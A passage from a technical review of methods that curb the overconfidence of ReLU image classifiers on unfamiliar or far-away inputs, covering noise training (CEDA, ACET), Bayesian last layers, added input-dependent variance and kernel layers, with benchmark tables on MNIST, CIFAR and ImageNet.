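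| Trained on | Softmax | Feature density | Extra class, affine logit | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9 | 47.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 70.6 | 35.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| SVHN | 23.7 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1 | 38.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 27.5 | 25.9 |

The two extra-class methods perform nearly the same, so the squares matter for far-away inputs and hardly at all for ordinary ones. Their lead over the other two methods, softmax and feature density, probably comes from the 300,000 training images, which those two did not use. Training on those images also pushes the network to keep unfamiliar features away from familiar ones, at least for inputs that resemble the images.

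### Noise images and their worst-case neighbours

Hein and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't change the architecture. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalises confidence on them. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurred it and stretched the contrast back to the full range.

Their simpler version, CEDA, uses only the noise images themselves. The stronger version is called adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), and its loss is

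average cross-entropy on familiar images + λ × average over noise images Z of the largest log-confidence within 0.3 of Z

where "within 0.3" means that no pixel changes by more than 0.3. The network can't compute this maximum exactly, so training approximates it with 40 small steps, each of which changes the image in the direction that raises confidence. At test time, the researchers attacked with 200 steps.

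The table shows mean confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The lowest possible value is 0.1.

| Images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case neighbours of noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

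CEDA lowered the network's confidence on noise images, but confidence stayed high on some inputs very close to them. ACET lowered it on most of those inputs too, and its test error was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for the plain network. Both methods also sharply reduced confidence on images of house numbers, though neither used any in training.

ACET did not lower the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on classrooms or CIFAR-100 photographs. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce where the image structure resembles the training data. The classroom results support this explanation, because ACET cut the confidence of a network trained on house numbers from 0.722 to 0.148 on the same images. Training on noise lowers a network's confidence on inputs that lack the structure of its classes, and classrooms share much of their structure with CIFAR-10 photographs.

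This also limits what ACET can do about feature collapse. The loss penalises a network that gives a noise image the features of a cat, so training works directly against collapse in the regions the noise covers. Outside those regions, nothing in the loss prevents the network from giving a photo of a classroom the features of a truck.

No theorem guarantees low confidence for ACET, and the theorem about rays still applies because the model is still a ReLU network. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test, which scales up noise images until confidence reaches 99.9%, and again projected the results back to valid pixel values.

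| Dataset | Median α, plain | Median α, ACET | ACET, above 95% after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.0% |

For the digits, the theorem no longer matters in practice, since no input will ever have pixels that large. For CIFAR-100, ACET did not change the median factor, but none of the projected images kept a confidence above 95%, compared with 99.8% of them for the plain network. The training evidently changed this network mostly inside the range of valid images.

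The house-number network was overconfident on half of the projected images. At α = 49.8, projection turns 98% of the pixels fully white. The training noise always had its contrast stretched, so it contained nothing like these almost blank images, which may be why the network was still overconfident.

### Uncertain weights in the last layer

Training normally produces one weight vector for the last layer, whereas a Bayesian treatment uses a probability distribution over weight vectors and averages the predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues did this for an already trained network with a Laplace approximation, which centres a normal distribution on the trained weights and takes its covariance from the curvature of the loss. The variance is smaller in directions where the training data constrain the weights more tightly.

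Take a classifier with two classes and a single logit w · z, where w has mean μ and covariance Σ. The logit then has mean m = μ · z and variance s² = zᵀΣz, and the averaged confidence is approximately

sigmoid(|m| / √(1 + πs²/8))

where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The variance lowers confidence without changing which class wins, so the classifier keeps its accuracy.

Along a ray with features αu + d, both m and s grow in proportion to α. Their ratio therefore settles at |μ · u| / √(π uᵀΣu / 8), which depends on the direction of u but not on its length. Bounding the top by ‖μ‖‖u‖ and the bottom by the smallest eigenvalue λ of Σ gives the theorem that Kristiadi and colleagues proved: the limiting confidence is at most

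sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

This bound is below 1, but it can be far above one half. In the two-input network, if μ = (1, −1) and each weight has a variance of 0.25, the bound is 0.989. The actual confidence is 0.845 at (2, 0), 0.954 at (10, 0) and 0.961 in the limit, so the far-away input still gets higher confidence than the training data.

The theorem's second part makes this more general. If the feature map has no constant terms, confidence approaches its limit from below as an input is scaled up. Linear regions are then cones with their tips at the origin, so the whole ray lies in one region, and scaling up a familiar input never lowers its confidence. A threshold that accepts the input therefore accepts every scaled-up copy. The limit does cap overconfidence, as Kristiadi and colleagues say, but it doesn't help reject far-away inputs when it is above the confidence scores of familiar ones.

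Trained networks do have constant terms, and most behaved much better than this. For two-class problems, mean confidence on noise images multiplied by 100 was between 50.6% and 67.5%, compared with at least 98.8% for the ordinary networks. The paper has no theorem for more than two classes, but it includes an experiment for that case with noise multiplied by 2,000.

| Trained on | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | Lowest possible |
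|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 10% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 1% |

The method almost solved the problem on three datasets but failed on the digits, where AUROC was 0.096 and the noise nearly always scored higher than the real digits. This is possibly because the features of the scaled noise pointed in a direction that the digits had already constrained. A Laplace approximation over all the layers reduced the digit network's confidence on the noise to 55.6%, but it also lowered confidence on real digits (92.9% against 98.4%) and made predictions much slower.

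The prior variance also needs tuning. Raising it lowers confidence everywhere, including on familiar inputs, so Kristiadi and colleagues chose a value that balanced accurate predictions on held-out images against low confidence on uniform noise.

Collapsed features defeat this method too, since the confidence is 0.845 at both (2, 0) and (2, 1000).

### Variance that grows with the raw input

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, traced the remaining overconfidence to how fast a logit's mean and variance grow. The mean grows like α and the variance like α², so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean. Confidence would fall to 1/K if the variance grew faster than α².

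To get this growth, they place infinitely many ReLUs along each input coordinate, all facing away from the origin, and give each one a random weight with mean 0. At a coordinate value x, the units with their kink c between 0 and x are on, and each contributes variance in proportion to (x − c)². Adding these up gives the integral of (x − c)² from 0 to x, which is x³/3. For n input coordinates, the variance added to every logit is

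v(x) = (a/3n) (|x₁|³ + … + |xₙ|³)

where a sets its size. The added random function is a Gaussian process with mean 0, so it leaves the average logits alone. Its variance is tiny near the origin, where the researchers assume the data lie after centring and scaling, so they can add it to a trained network without any further training.

Their theorem states that the probability of each of the K classes tends to 1/K as any nonzero input is multiplied by a growing factor α. The mean of each logit grows like α and its standard deviation like α^1.5, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation shrinks like 1/√α. The proof relies on approximations to the network and to the average of the softmax. The exact average has the same limit, because independent logits with equal variances that dominate their means each have a 1/K chance of being the largest.

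The added variance depends on x rather than φ(x), so it remains even when features collapse. The table's values come from the two-input network with fixed weights, using a = 0.01 and the approximation above for each logit.

| Input | Ordinary confidence | With the added variance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| (2, 10) | 0.881 | 0.825 |
| (2, 100) | 0.881 | 0.520 |
| (2, 1000) | 0.881 | 0.501 |
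| (10, 0) | 0.99995 | 0.9996 |
| (100, 0) | above 0.99999 | 0.980 |
| (1000, 0) | above 0.99999 | 0.775 |

Confidence falls faster in the collapsed direction because the mean does not grow there. At a threshold of 0.85, the accepted region extends vertically from (2, 0) to about x₂ = 7.9, but along the horizontal axis it extends to about x₁ = 508. A larger a would shrink the region in both directions.

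The drawback is that the added term treats all input coordinates alike, so it would also flag the distant planet's temperature, and for images it depends on raw pixel values. Kristiadi and colleagues found that the input term had little effect near the data, so they added the same kind of variance to the features of every hidden layer. Collapse can make these hidden-layer terms useless, but it can't cancel the input term, because adding variances never reduces the total.

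With the terms on all layers, the method reduced confidence on scaled test images to the minimum on all four datasets, including the digits on which the Bayesian last layer had failed. The gains on ordinary unfamiliar images were uneven. The next table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted when 95% of familiar images are accepted, averaged over five test sets.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
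|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Bayesian last layer | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| With added variance, tuned on familiar images | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
| With added variance, tuned on familiar images and noise | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

Although the CIFAR-100 classifier's confidence is guaranteed to be limited infinitely far from the training data, it still accepts 63% of unfamiliar images, too many to be useful for rejecting them. Tuning on noise also made the probabilities for familiar images slightly less accurate. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that unfamiliar images often lie close to the training data, and a single size parameter per layer cannot give high variance to the unfamiliar images and low variance to the training data.

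### Kernels in every layer

Khanna and colleagues replace the affine layers and ReLUs with kernel layers, in the network whose unwanted wide kernels and zero vectors came up in the case of kernels on raw inputs. A layer receives a vector h, computes

sⱼ = (βⱼ/βⱼ⁰) exp(−βⱼ‖h − cⱼ‖²)

for each of its kernels, and outputs a weighted sum of learned vectors, one per kernel. βⱼ is large for a narrow kernel, and βⱼ⁰ is its value before training. The last layer has one kernel per class and no weighted sum, so its outputs are the class scores.

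Each layer computes a factor that shrinks the next layer's kernel values for distant inputs. This factor is the layer's highest kernel value multiplied by the factor from the layer before. The next layer multiplies the factor by 1.05, caps the result at 1, and multiplies all its kernel values by it. If the highest value in the first of four layers is 0.1 and the kernels keep their initial widths, the input's final score is at most 0.1 × 1.05³ ≈ 0.116, even if it lands exactly on a centre in every later layer.

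The same calculation gives a bound for any number of layers, though Khanna and colleagues state no theorem. With L layers, no class score exceeds 1.05^(L−1) times the highest first-layer kernel value times the peak heights of the later hidden layers. The acceptance region is therefore bounded in the network's input space, and collapse in later layers cannot make it unbounded. The bound can still be loose, because a kernel that narrows during training has a peak above 1, which can offset a low factor in the product.

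Training starts by placing the centres of every layer with k-means clustering on one batch and deriving the widths from the distances within that batch. Gradient descent then adjusts all the centres, widths and weights.

On MNIST, a network with four such layers classified over 97.5% of test digits correctly. It distinguished them from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.95 and accepted 32% of the clothing as digits at the usual threshold. Hein and colleagues' plain convolutional network did better, with an AUROC of 0.972 and 12% of the clothing accepted. Khanna and colleagues attribute the difference to their network's lack of convolutions. They couldn't use many more layers because repeated multiplication by numbers below 1 shrinks the training signal.

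For larger problems, the method uses four or five kernel layers on top of a frozen, pretrained image network. The bound then applies to that network's features instead of the images, so feature collapse matters again.

They expect collapse to be rarer in CLIP and DINOv2, two general-purpose image networks, because these were trained on much more data than a typical classifier and without a loss for sorting images into fixed classes. They call this a hypothesis and found no thorough study that confirms or refutes it. One of their experiments gives indirect evidence. They trained one to four layers on CLIP features, and as they added layers, AUROC fell with ReLU layers but rose slightly with kernel layers. This suggests that ReLU layers can cause collapse even on good features, but it doesn't show that the CLIP features themselves were free of collapse.

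The table gives AUROCs on DINOv2 features. In each cell, the first number is for unfamiliar images similar to the training data and the second is for clearly different ones. Generalised entropy is a score computed from the softmax probabilities. The last column is for a variant of the Mahalanobis distance to class centres.

| Familiar images | Softmax confidence | Generalised entropy | Kernel layers | Mahalanobis variant |
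|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.867 / 0.903 | 0.970 / 0.979 | 0.960 / 0.976 | 0.983 / 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.839 / 0.873 | 0.884 / 0.917 | 0.892 / 0.932 | 0.952 / 0.975 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.791 / 0.863 | 0.880 / 0.941 | 0.902 / 0.968 | 0.948 / 0.989 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.678 / 0.730 | 0.702 / 0.752 | 0.788 / 0.926 | 0.838 / 0.963 |

Khanna and colleagues emphasise that the kernel layers beat softmax confidence on every task. Some of that gap may be numerical. They report a false positive rate of exactly 100% for softmax confidence in most comparisons, as happens when many confidences round to 1 and tie. Generalised entropy uses the same softmax output and does slightly better than the kernel layers on CIFAR-10, so that output contained the information needed for detection there. On the full ImageNet task, the kernel layers clearly beat both softmax confidence and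 generalised entropy.

The Mahalanobis variant was better than the kernel layers in every row and needs no training beyond estimating means and covariances. The features also mattered a lot. On CIFAR-10, the kernel layers scored 0.889 against similar images when they used features from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and 0.960 when they used DINOv2 features. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even with DINOv2 features, the kernel layers had a false positive rate of 67% on similar images.
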